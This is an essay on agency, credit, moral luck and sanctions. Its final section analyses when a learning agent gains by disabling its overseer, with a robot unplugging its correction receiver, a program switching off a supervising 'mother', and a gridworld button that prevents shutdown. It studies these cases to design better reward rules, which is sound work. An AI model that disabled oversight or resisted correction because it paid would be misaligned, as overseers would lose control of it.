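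The definition faces two objections. Magill points out that a blink is too quick for feedback to guide it. A neurophysiologist who detects an intention to blink and triggers the blink therefore meets all three conditions, although he has taken over as completely as before. *Agential Systems* adds that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient. Bishop already lets the assistant carry signals out of the brain, so he can hardly object to a second agent carrying signals back to it.

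Magill tries to save Peacocke's ban by distinguishing between a movement that depends on another person's intention and one whose causal route goes through that intention. The patient with the broken device depends on the assistant's intention to hold the wires, but the causal route from the patient's intention to her movement goes through the wires, not through the assistant's intention. In the neurophysiologist's case, the route does go through his intention, since he has to learn what the patient wants and then decide to bring it about.

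Magill also considers an intervener who installs a switch between a person's intentions and her movements and sometimes uses it to block what she does. Magill sees nothing deviant about the movements the intervener permits. We don't deny that people act when they do what their restraints allow. The intervener's position is close to that of a reviewer who can only approve or reject commands.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that whether a person keeps her agency when a second agent is involved depends on what the second agent is trying to do. A helper who has pledged always to serve her goals, whatever the helper wants, is like a reliable prosthesis, and the two share responsibility for what they do together. Someone who intervenes to secure an outcome that he wants takes her agency away, even if the outcome is close to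 the one she intended. In Buckareff's example, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, while a neuroscientist called Mary intends Maria to give to some famine relief organisation and intervenes to make sure that she does. Buckareff thinks that a device that intervenes when a person's intentions fit those of its designer also takes away her agency, because the designer is acting through it.

Bishop's remark about matching makes this contrast less clear than it looks. A pledge to serve someone's goals is also a policy, and the helper can still break it. If the patient lacks control because the helper could do otherwise, the pledge does not restore that control. I think Buckareff's view is more plausible for helpers who act on the agent's instructions, but few overseers do, since they usually serve somebody else.

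Corrections can also come earlier and change the agent's goal. Buckareff discusses neuroscientists who press a button that makes a man called Plum reason more selfishly, so that he is certain to decide on a murder. Buckareff concludes that Plum does not even make the decision, because the neuroscientists guide his deliberation from outside. Magill considers an intervener who alters how a person's will responds to her reasons, and compares this to brainwashing. We would probably not hold her responsible, but Magill sees no reason to deny that she acts. Plum's neuroscientists steer one decision, while Magill's intervener changes how the person makes all of them. An agent with a lasting new goal may well act for itself when it pursues that goal, even if someone else gave it the goal.

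### Three things a reviewer might do

The invoice program from the first section has a reviewer between it and the mail server. Credit for a delivery in the everyday sense, meaning whose achievement it is, depends on what the reviewer does. (Which command a training rule should strengthen is a separate question.)

- **The reviewer relays the command.** The program proposes the right address, and the reviewer lets the command run.
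- **The reviewer improves it.** The program proposes a wrong address, and the reviewer sees from the invoice which customer it was meant for and corrects it.
- **The reviewer substitutes another.** The program proposes an email, but the reviewer discards it because he is posting printed statements to all customers that day. The statement happens to include the invoice.

Peacocke's patient only forms an intention, but the program has already issued a command, which is its own work whatever happens next. We can still apply the theories to the rest of the chain if we treat the command that runs as they treat a bodily movement. The table shows who would then get credit for the delivery.

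| Account | Relays | Improves | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate causation | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Sensitivity to the intention | Program | Program | Reviewer |
| Sensitivity with Bishop's feedback condition | Program, unless only the reviewer gets the feedback | Program, unless only the reviewer gets the feedback | Reviewer |
| Peacocke's ban, as Magill reads it | Program, if the reviewer only releases the command | Reviewer | Reviewer |
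| Guidance | Probably both | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Lumer's test | Program | Program for trivial changes, reviewer for important ones | Reviewer |
| Buckareff's distinction | Shared if the reviewer serves the program's goals, otherwise reviewer | Shared if the reviewer serves the program's goals, otherwise reviewer | Reviewer |

Even a relayed command causes trouble, as when a program's command to email a customer needs a reviewer's approval before it runs. Requiring immediate causation is too strict here, because any approval step comes between the command and its running. Peacocke's ban on causal chains that run through another agent's intention to produce the result has an odd effect if the reviewer types out an identical command instead of clicking a button. The chain then runs through the reviewer's intention to send that email, so the program loses the credit, although the same message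 goes to the same customer.

Di Nucci describes a similar case in which Ian shoots Jen while an invisible superhero watches, ready to steer the bullet if necessary. The shot is accurate, so the superhero does nothing. Di Nucci suggests that Ian and the superhero may both have guidance and may both kill Jen intentionally, since the superhero could easily have saved her. A reviewer who watches a correct command go through is in much the same position as the superhero or Frankfurt's coasting driver.

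The improved command shows what is wrong with sensitivity as a standard of credit. If the program had meant to bill a different customer, the reviewer would have put in that customer's address. So the command that ran was sensitive to the program's intention, but only because the reviewer ignored what the program proposed. It would be strange to give the program full credit for a delivery that its own command would have prevented. In Di Nucci's other version of the shooting, the superhero takes hold of the bullet halfway and guides it exactly where Ian meant it to go. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen.

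Di Nucci's verdict would be too harsh if it covered every improvement, since the reviewer might only have fixed a misspelt greeting. Lumer's test handles this well, because the program would still have sent the invoice if it had known that someone would correct the greeting, but not if it had known that the address was wrong.

Almost nobody would give the program credit for the substituted statement. Bernstein (2018), in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, describes a case where this kind of verdict is less obvious. Assassin A shoots at a victim and misses. The noise wakes assassin B, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same person, and B shoots the victim dead. A intended the death and made a difference, since B would otherwise have slept on. The victim even died from a gunshot, as A had planned. Bernstein still holds that A only attempted murder. If so, causing a result that closely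 matches one's plan is not enough to make that result one's own doing.

Keil doubts that anyone ever intends a result no matter how it comes about, though an agent might say it did to claim the credit. Someone who says "so be it" about an accident she could not have foreseen has accepted what happened, but she did not intend it.

### Success through skill

Ernest Sosa's theory offers a third answer to the question of whether to judge the attempt or the result. It comes mainly from his work on knowledge, but he applies it to intentional action as well. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Judgment and Agency*, a review of his book of that name, gives the three terms he uses for beliefs and other representations. Applied to action, they come to this:

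- An attempt is **accurate** if it succeeds.
- It is **adroit** if it exercises a skill that is at least minimally reliable.
- It is **apt** if its success manifests that skill.

Sosa's usual example is an archer. A good archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. The shot was accurate and adroit but not apt, because the arrow hit the target thanks to the wind. The lucky guess that defused the bomb was accurate but neither adroit nor apt.

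An apt attempt must succeed because of the agent's skill, so being both skilful and successful is not enough. This matters most for the substituted invoice. Suppose that the discarded email was perfect. A judge of attempts would give the program full marks, and so would a judge of results, since the customer has the invoice. On Sosa's standard, however, the attempt was not apt, because the program's skill did not bring about the delivery. The delivery can be apt when the reviewer merely releases a correct command, but not when he corrects the address, although the program may have shown skill in drawing up the invoice.

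The main objection is that "manifests" raises the same problem as "in the right way". Suppose that Di Nucci's superhero admires good marksmanship and steers bullets only for people who shoot well. A skilled shooter's bullet drifts off course, and the superhero guides it to the target. The shooter succeeds because of her skill, since the superhero would not have helped a bad shot. But her success does not seem to manifest her skill, so we can't explain what "manifests" means just by saying that the skill must cause the success.

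A defender can reply that we understand the relation well enough without a definition, as we do when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves Sosa relying on judgment about particular cases, as Tännsjö does. The word "apt" does not give an evaluator a rule to apply to a long record of overruled commands.

To apply the standard, we must also decide whose skill is in question. *Agential Systems* suggests treating the patient and the neurophysiologist as parts of one larger agent. If we treat the program and its reviewer the same way, the corrected invoice may well be apt, because the pair reliably catches wrong addresses. The company can then take credit for a good system, even though the program got the address wrong.

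## Judging people by their attempts or by the results

On Sosa's view, an archer earns no credit for a hit that was due to the wind. Luck seems to have more influence on blame. Suppose two drivers both neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one car, the brakes fail, and the child dies. The other driver gets home without having to brake hard. They are equally careless, and neither controls where the child runs, but most people would blame the first driver much more.

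Courts often punish the same conduct differently depending on its result. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar in Massachusetts and skid on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while Peter hits a girl and faces between two and a half and fifteen years in prison.

### The control principle

The **control principle** is that we may judge people morally for something only to the extent that it depends on factors they control. Under this principle, two people who differ only in luck deserve the same judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) supports the principle with an example in which you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes once you learn that someone pushed her.

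Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel argued in a pair of papers that our ordinary judgments conflict with the principle that people should be judged only for what they can control. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, calls it "moral luck" when we still judge a person for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control. In one of his examples, a parent has left a baby in a running bath. As she races upstairs, she knows that if the baby has drowned she has done something awful, and that otherwise she has only been careless. Because she can work out both verdicts before she opens the door, Nagel thinks they are real moral judgments and not a passing reaction to bad news.

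Adam Smith thought we should judge people only by their intentions, though he admitted that hardly anyone manages it. Nagel replied that luck affects intentions too. A man who ran a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1930. His temperament and everything else that led to his choices also came from causes he didn't control. If we set aside everything that depends on luck, there may be nothing left to judge. Nagel thought the problem had no solution.

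A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a kind of regret that a bystander won't, which Williams called agent-regret. Williams later accepted that morality, as Kant understood it, leaves no room for luck, but he thought that our overall assessment of a decision does depend on luck. If an artist abandons his family to paint, for example, we want to know whether he painted anything good. Williams concluded that morality in Kant's sense matters less than philosophers had supposed.

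### Equal blame for unequal results

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what a person is responsible for from how responsible he is. If two drivers are equally careless and only one hits and kills a child, Zimmerman holds that only that driver is responsible for a death, but that both are equally to blame.

Zimmerman applies this to other kinds of luck. Suppose George shoots Henry for insulting him, and Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason but is deaf and didn't hear the insult. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as blameworthy as George, although he has done nothing. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never learned to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated with a regime like the Nazis', but Hanna does not think she is as culpable as someone who did.

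The simpler position, which excludes luck in results but accepts luck in circumstances, needs a reason for treating the two differently. Robert Hartman doubts that there is one. He imagines three people who set out to commit murder. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman says that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, and that by analogy Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. The comparison between Sneezy and Off-Target is the weak point, because Sneezy had the same plan and was about to carry it out, so it is natural to think her just as bad. Jenny is a more convincing example of luck in circumstances, but she never formed a murderous plan, so we can learn little from her case about people who did.

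Other philosophers hold that results matter in themselves. Michael Moore points out that we feel more guilt when we cause harm and more resentment when others do, and thinks the best explanation is that causing harm makes people more blameworthy. Michael Otsuka gives results a smaller role. He thinks that nobody is blameworthy unless she could have avoided all blame, so a careful driver who kills a dog is blameless. But he thinks someone who chooses to drive recklessly accepts a gamble, and is more to blame if she causes harm.

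Matthew Talbert argued against this view in 2024 using a case in which two assassins shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him, and in another, it took both. Theories of causation differ on which version has each assassin contributing more to the death. If blame depended on that contribution, we would need to choose a theory of causation to know how blameworthy the assassins were, which Talbert finds implausible. He concludes that neither the contribution nor the result affects how much they are to blame. This is a good argument against the idea that blame grows with causal contribution, but Otsuka could reply that any contribution is enough for the harm to count toward blame.

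Susan Wolf suggests that we confuse blame with how we expect people to respond to harm they cause. A decent driver who has killed a child will feel worse than one who only might have, and will offer more to the family, even if she is no more to blame. Darren Domsky replies that we not only want the unlucky driver to feel worse but also judge that driver more blameworthy.

### Results as evidence

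We may also judge people by results because we can't see their attempts clearly. We seldom know how determined a would-be murderer was or how carelessly someone drove, and a death is some evidence of either. If we knew that two drivers had been equally careless, we would learn nothing more about their carelessness from the fact that only one of them killed someone.

David Enoch compares judging people morally to judging a basketball coach who has to choose a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice by the odds as she knew them, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch adds that how well someone chose predicts her future conduct better than how that one choice turned out.

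This explains why results influence us without implying that luck changes what anyone deserves, but it does not justify sentencing people by results. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis grants that successful attempts are more likely to have been wholehearted, but he calls success very unreliable evidence because a determined attempt can fail and a halfhearted one can succeed. If older criminals tended to be more determined, age might be better evidence than success, but we would still think it unjust to sentence people by age.

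### Punishment as a lottery

Even if people who succeed at a crime and people who fail are equally to blame, the state might have another reason to punish them differently. In Lewis's example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with the same malice and effort. Dee hits and Dum misses, so the court executes Dee and gives Dum a short prison sentence. Lewis can't justify this difference by what they deserve or by how dangerous they are. Deterrence doesn't explain it either, because a man who shoots to kill makes no separate choice about whether to succeed.

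Lewis then proposes that the practice is a lottery in disguise. Imagine that the state punishes everyone who exposes a victim to a risk of death with an equal risk of death. If the court finds that the risk was 80%, the criminal draws from ten straws, eight of them short, and dies if he draws a short one. Lewis alters this system one step at a time and argues that no step makes it less just:

1. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret.
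2. The official announces the result at once.
3. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that the trial still matters when everyone knows the accused has won.
4. A re-enactment of the crime with a stand-in victim replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in dies.
5. The original crime takes the place of the re-enactment, and the criminal loses if the real victim died.

The last version is our present practice. Its advantage is that nobody has to calculate the risk. Suppose murder carries a sentence of 30 years and a failed attempt 5. Someone who imposes an 80% risk of death then faces 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 years on average, and someone who imposes a 40% risk faces 15.

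So if an open lottery would be just, our practice is too. Lewis imagines a debate about whether the lottery would be just. One side argues that everyone faces the same odds, and that we accept lotteries as fair when we have to assign a burden that we can't divide. The other replies that some of the equally guilty die while the rest go free. Lewis thinks the first side is winning the argument but suspects that the second is right.

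In Pomona College's course notes *Punishment lottery*, a student objects that equal risks in Lewis's lottery still end in unequal punishments. The lecturer answers that people who lose an ordinary lottery can't complain, since they chose to buy a ticket. Another student, in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), says that Lewis shows at most that such a lottery is acceptable and doesn't explain why anyone would want one.

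One of Lewis's footnotes suggests a further test. If the victim's risk were known to be exactly one half, the state could reverse the lottery and execute the criminal only if the victim survived. The odds would be the same, so this should be just as fair. But hardly anyone would accept a system that executed people who missed and gave short sentences to those who killed. Part of the problem is practical, because criminals would have a reason to aim better. But the system would seem perverse even if they couldn't, which suggests that most people do not regard the victim's death as just a random draw. Lewis can reply that they mistake bad luck in the lottery for greater guilt. If so, the lottery might justify our practice without explaining why we have it.

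### Rating a decision after seeing how it turned out

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people confuse bad luck with bad choices. They acknowledge that a result can be good evidence about a decision when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not. So they told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so that the result could add no evidence about the decision.

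In one experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The researchers asked eight participants whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but they still rated the successes higher.

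In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, won, and then switched to the ordinary deck, which was a mistake because the red card was a sign that the unknown deck had more red cards than black. In another condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, lost, and sensibly switched. The students preferred the lucky classmate to the one who had chosen better. When the classmate in the first condition won both times, 13 students became more willing to let him or her choose again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate in the second condition lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

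*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation study online with 692 participants, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

Unlike Baron and Hershey's participants, most of theirs said that the outcome should count when asked, with an average above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 leaned towards no, and they too rated the successful decision higher, by 0.75 points. So the effect is robust, but most of these people were not violating a standard they accepted. Some may also have taken the question to be about possible outcomes, which a good physician does consider. People seem to reject luck more readily in the abstract. Nautilus' *How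 Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* reports that 90% of people polled denied that luck should matter morally, although the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues found that it swayed their judgments of particular cases.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Rating a decision differs from blaming someone for it. Cushman varied three things in short stories: whether the agent believed an action would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, a sculpture student welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she expects the heat to burn his hand, whether she wants it to, and whether he is burned or lets go in time. Cushman asked one group of 160 people how wrong the behaviour was and another 160 how much blame the agent deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in their answers that each factor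 explained.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that harm would follow | 62% | 50% |
| Desire for harm | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm occurred | 3% | 22% |

Cushman found that people's answers about punishment resembled their answers about blame, while their answers about permissibility resembled those about wrongness. So people weigh the attempt and the result differently for different purposes.

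Nagel had suggested that culpability is roughly a person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome, which would mean no blame when either is zero. Cushman's participants came closer to adding the two. They assigned some blame for pure accidents and a good deal for malicious attempts that did no harm.

People were also more lenient towards a failed attempt if the same harm then happened for an unrelated reason. If Grace put sugar in her friend's coffee, believing it was poison, they would blame her less if the friend died of something else than if the friend lived. Neither judging by attempts nor judging by results explains this. Cushman proposes that people use two separate processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and consider the agent's state of mind. If something else caused the friend's death, the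 search for a cause ends there, and Grace gets less blame.

When Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery asked some participants to judge both a lucky and an unlucky agent, the great majority blamed them equally. When each participant read about only one agent, those who read about the harm assigned more blame. Punishment depended on the result more than blame did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all of the difference in blame was associated with differences in how negligent people thought the agent had been. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, calls reasoning from a result to a state of mind "backwards inference". Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń later found in ten preregistered experiments that people who know about a harm think it was more probable beforehand, and therefore see more negligence.

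These findings support the idea that people treat results as evidence and use them badly. They are less conclusive about why. Someone who already wants to blame a driver may call him negligent to justify it, which would produce the same correlation. And Cushman's stories stated what the agent believed and wanted, but harm still increased blame. Comparing two cases side by side may also encourage people to be consistent. Still, most people who notice that two agents differ only in luck do not defend blaming one of them more. Both their views about punishment and the law are less settled.

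### How criminal law treats attempts

For a long time, English courts had no general offence of attempt. The treatise chapter *§ 27.02 General Principles* dates the offence to 1784 and says that until then "a miss was as good as a mile". At first, an attempt was only a misdemeanour, however serious the intended crime.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, takes the opposite approach. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, someone is guilty of an attempt if his purpose is to commit the crime and he takes a "substantial step" towards it. For most offences, the Code ranks the attempt as seriously as the completed crime, because its drafters cared mainly about the offender's state of mind. Many states have adopted the provision in whole or in part. The exceptions are the gravest felonies, including murder, for which an attempt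 ranks one degree lower. The drafters reasoned that someone who sets out to kill expects to succeed, so a heavier penalty for failing would add little deterrence.

Elsewhere, the law allows larger reductions for attempts. California generally halves the prison term, and German judges can choose whether to impose a lighter sentence.

Some attempts could never have succeeded, such as Grace's attempt to kill her friend with sugar. USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, notes in its commentary on a set of model criminal codes that some jurisdictions accept impossibility as a defence. Under the Model Penal Code, however, Grace is guilty of attempted murder because courts must judge her by the facts as she believed them to be. A court may reduce the charge or dismiss the case if the method was so hopeless that neither the act nor the person is dangerous, as when someone tries to kill by sticking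 pins in a doll. The Code also doesn't punish people for trying to do something legal that they wrongly believe is a crime, such as dancing.

Gideon Yaffe defends punishing attempts with the transfer principle, which holds that if the state may legitimately make some conduct a crime, it may also make it a crime to attempt that conduct. He supports the principle by arguing that someone who tries to do something has an intention that commits her to everything that doing it involves, and that this commitment guides her conduct. If she has the ability and the opportunity, and doesn't change her mind, she will do it. Grace was committed to her friend's death in the same way as a successful poisoner, so her commitment is a proper concern of the law for the same reasons as the poisoner's.

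Yaffe's account also applies to the woman who pushes at a brick wall to show that it will stand. Holguín and Lederman say that she is trying to push it over, though she does not intend to. On Yaffe's view she is not attempting to push it over, because none of her intentions commits her to the wall's falling. That seems the better result for criminal law, even if the looser use of "try" is good English. The transfer principle permits legislators to punish attempts, but it doesn't specify how severely.

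### Sanctions for acts and sanctions for harm

Economists judge how large a sanction should be by asking what it will make people do. Steven Shavell compared sanctions for dangerous acts with sanctions for the harm they cause. Suppose a firm can save money by storing chemicals in a way that creates a 1% chance of a spill costing $1,000,000. The expected harm is $10,000, so the firm should do it only if it saves more than that. The state could fine every firm that stores chemicals this way $10,000, or it could make firms that have a spill pay the full $1,000,000. If the state always catches them, firms pay $10,000 on average under either rule, so the two rules deter equally.

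The fine and the sanction for harm no longer work equally well when conditions are less convenient. A firm with assets of only $100,000 can't pay for a spill. With a 1% chance of a spill, its expected loss is at most $1,000, so the sanction for harm deters it far too little. It could pay the $10,000 fine. But to set the fine correctly, regulators must know how likely a spill is, and they have to inspect every warehouse. A court that deals only with spills has to measure the damage, but it handles only one case in a hundred.

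Shavell applied similar reasoning to attempts. Prison sentences have an upper limit, so legislators can't always lengthen them enough to offset the chance of escaping punishment. Suppose that half of all murder attempts succeed and that the sentence for murder is 30 years. If the state punishes only successful attempts, someone who is sure to be caught faces an expected sentence of 15 years. If it also gives 30 years for failed attempts, he faces 30. This answers the Model Penal Code's drafters, at least for offenders who realise they may fail. There is still a reason to treat people who stop partway more leniently, since they have less to gain by stopping if they already face the full penalty.

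In this analysis, results matter only because of what they let the state observe and enforce. Bengt Holmström stated the underlying point precisely in 1979, in a model of an employer who wants to reward effort but can't see it. The employer sees an output *x* and may also see some further signal *y*. Holmström showed that pay should depend on *y* unless *x* already contains everything that the two together reveal about the effort *a*. In symbols, *y* should be ignored only if the probability of seeing both can be written as

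f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

where effort appears only in the part that doesn't contain *y*.

Suppose a farm's crop fails in 10% of wet years under a diligent manager and 50% under a lazy one, but in 90% of droughts under either. The manager has no influence on the rain, but the owner should still take it into account when judging a failed harvest, because failure in a wet year is five times as likely under a lazy manager, while failure in a drought is equally likely under both. If the owner tossed a coin after the harvest, the result should not affect anybody's pay, because it would give no information about the manager's work.

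The same condition also determines when to ignore results. If the owner could watch the manager work all day, the harvest would add nothing to what she knew about his effort, and paying him by it would only expose him to risk. Baron and Hershey's participants were in much the same position. They knew everything that the physician knew, so the patient's death gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. A court that has to decide how carefully someone maintained his brakes knows much less, so an accident can properly influence its view. But Holmström's condition establishes only whether a signal is worth using. How much pay should vary with the signal depends on how strongly it indicates effort, and Lewis's complaint was that courts give success far more weight than it deserves as evidence. Holmström's model is also about incentives, so it can't establish what anyone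 deserves.

### When a heavier sanction buys more evasion

All this assumes that people respond to a sanction only by changing whether or how they commit the offence. They can also spend money to avoid getting caught. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that high fines are a cheap substitute for policing, since raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Arun Malik pointed out in 1990 that high fines are no longer cheap if offenders respond by hiding their offences, because the money they spend on hiding is wasted.

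Let *F* be the fine and *p(x)* the chance of getting caught after spending *x* on evasion. An offender chooses *x* to minimise his total expected cost:

x + p(x) × F

A higher fine makes every reduction in an offender's chance of getting caught more valuable, so he spends more to avoid it. For example, suppose that if he spends x, his chance of getting caught is p(x) = 1 / (2(1 + x)), with amounts in thousands of dollars. If he spends nothing, the police catch him half the time.

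| Fine | Spending on evasion | Chance of getting caught | Expected fine | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | 3 | 12.5% | 4 | 7 |

The larger fine still deters some people, since an offence worth $5,000 to the offender no longer pays. But anyone who stands to gain more than $7,000 will go ahead, spend three times as much on hiding the offence and get caught half as often. Quadrupling the fine therefore only doubles the expected fine, which would have quadrupled without evasion.

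What people hide depends on what the state punishes. Punishing dangerous acts encourages firms to mislead inspectors, while punishing harm encourages them to conceal the damage. A drunk driver who has hit a pedestrian may drive off instead of calling an ambulance, and the larger the penalty for a death, the more he has to gain by escaping. A separate penalty for leaving the scene helps only if the police can catch drivers who leave.

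Louis Kaplow and Shavell proposed in 1994 that offenders who report themselves should pay a reduced fine. With the larger fine in the example, an offender would rather report himself and pay slightly under $7,000 than spend $3,000 on evasion and risk the full $32,000 fine. The offence would be almost as unattractive as before, the state would collect more than the $4,000 it could otherwise expect, and nobody would spend money on evasion.

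## One overruled agent under five scoring rules

Offenders in Malik's model spend money on evasion whenever it saves them more than it costs. A learning agent can face the same tradeoff, and whether it gains from evasion depends on how its designers score it.

Suppose a warehouse robot can choose between two jobs. **Action A** is to deliver a pallet through a short corridor, for a reward of 10. People work in the corridor, so the overseer thinks the trip is harmful, but the reward doesn't account for the danger. Half of the time, she sends the robot the long way round, which makes the delivery late and reduces the reward to 2. **Action B** is to load a van, for a reward of 7, and she never blocks it. The robot can also unplug its remote-control receiver before it sets off. This prevents her from redirecting it, but the lost time reduces the reward by 1.

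Its designers could use any of these rules:

1. Score what happened, and credit the proposed action.
2. Score what happened, and credit the executed action.
3. Use rule 1, but subtract a penalty *k* each time the overseer blocks a proposal.
4. Pay what the proposal would have earned if it had gone through, according to a prediction.
5. Pay the overseer's own rating of the proposal.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys systems that keep a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. It calls the first three rules "naive", "safe action" and "adaption penalty". It also lists a method that trains on both the penalised proposal and the executed action. In the warehouse, that method gives A the same value as rule 3.

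### What the robot learns to do

Under rule 1, a robot that proposes A earns 10 half of the time and 2 the other half, an average of 6. Loading the van earns 7. Unplugging the receiver and then taking the corridor earns 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot unplugs it. The robot would avoid the dangerous job and load the van, as the overseer wants, only if it couldn't reach the receiver.

Under rule 2, the estimate for A changes only when the robot actually goes through the corridor, and then it earns 10. Redirected trips count towards the estimate for the long way. A is worth 10 and unplugging first is worth 9, so the robot leaves the receiver alone. But the overseer's corrections never teach it to stop proposing the corridor, and half of the time it goes through.

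This result assumes that the robot's forecasts also ignore corrections. Suppose the robot decides whether to unplug the receiver before it chooses a job. Q-learning, a standard method, scores the next situation by its best available action, so leaving the receiver alone is worth 10. Another method, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, scores the next situation by the action that actually takes place. Half of the time that action is the long way, so leaving the receiver alone is worth only 6, and the robot unplugs it. From here on, rule 2 means the version that ignores corrections throughout.

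Rule 3 strengthens the robot's reason to resist. With a penalty of 4, proposing A is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4, but unplugging first is still worth 9, because nobody can block a robot that has no receiver. The penalty is useful only when the robot can't disable anything. In that case, if loading the van were worth 5, a robot under rule 1 would prefer the corridor at 6, and any penalty above 2 would make it load the van instead.

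Under rule 4, the robot receives 10 for proposing A whether or not the overseer redirects it, and 9 for unplugging first. Hudson proposes a rule of this type, with a small bonus for accepting corrections.

The answer under rule 5 depends on the overseer. Suppose she rates a corridor trip at −5 when she recognises the danger and 10 when she doesn't, and always rates the van at 7. If she recognises the danger half the time, the corridor averages 2.5 and the robot loads the van. The van scores higher on average as long as she recognises the danger more than a fifth of the time. But if she wrongly sees danger in a safe corridor, the company loses 3 on every corridor trip the robot gives up.

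Unplugging the receiver doesn't improve these ratings, as long as the robot can't interfere with them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) protects them by collecting feedback independently of the action the agent takes. In *MONA* (2025), the overseer also estimates how much an action will help later, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead itself.

### When disabling the overseer pays

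The general condition needs five letters:

- *V* is the reward for A when it goes through (10).
- *v* is the reward when the overseer replaces it (2).
- *p* is the probability that she replaces it (0.5).
- *c* is the cost of disabling her (1).
- *k* is the penalty for a blocked attempt, which is zero under rule 1.

Proposing A without disabling her is worth, on average,

(1 − p)V + p(v − k) = V − p(V − v + k)

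and disabling her first is worth V − c. Disabling therefore beats plain A when

**p(V − v + k) > c**

The left side is the robot's expected loss from leaving her in charge. Under rule 1 it is 0.5 × 8 = 4, four times the loss from disabling. A penalty of 4 raises the expected loss to 6.

Under rules 2 and 4, A is worth V however often the overseer steps in, so the robot behaves as if *p* were zero. Disabling the receiver is then worse by exactly *c*, which may be small. Hudson notes that the transformation does not strictly discourage an action that prevents updates if the agent loses nothing by taking it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a similar problem for a scheme that gives an agent the same reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. Such an agent might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button. If the robot could use the receiver's battery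 to gain an extra 2, unplugging would be worth 11, and it would unplug the receiver even though it had no reason to avoid being redirected.

The inequality compares disabling only with plain A. For disabling to be the robot's best choice, it must also beat loading the van, so V − c must exceed 7. If disabling cost 3.50, it would beat plain A under rule 1, but loading the van would be better still. If it cost 1, even a robot that always loads the van, and is therefore never corrected, would gain by disabling the overseer.

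*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a learning program, the "child", that can do its own task or bring water to someone thirsty for a reward of 3. If it proposes to neglect a request, a "mother" program ends its turn with no reward. The child can also switch the mother off. By Balogh's formula, this earns the child more reward once its own task earns more than about 3.7 per step, although the child would otherwise obey. In every simulation run where the task earned 6, the child often switched the mother off.

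When the mother corrected the child's mistakes instead of ending its turn, the child almost never switched her off. But it didn't learn to help either, because she did the work for it. In the warehouse, this would be like raising *v* to 10. The robot would have no more reason than the invoice program to resist correction or improve its proposals.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built the original version of Hudson's grid puzzle, in which a detour to a button prevents shutdown. The program loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Half of the time, a tile on the way holds it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports uninterrupted scores of 42 for the direct path and 38 for the detour, so pressing the button loses 4 points. An interrupted program ends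 with about −100, so leaving the tile active has an expected loss of 0.5 × (42 + 100) = 71 points. By the same inequality, a program that maximises its reward will press the button, because 71 is greater than 4. Leike and colleagues measure safety only by the reward in uninterrupted episodes, which favours the direct path, as rules 2 and 4 would.

An agent that doesn't understand its situation may leave the button alone for other reasons. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave this grid to language models without explaining the tiles. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to the best safety score, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

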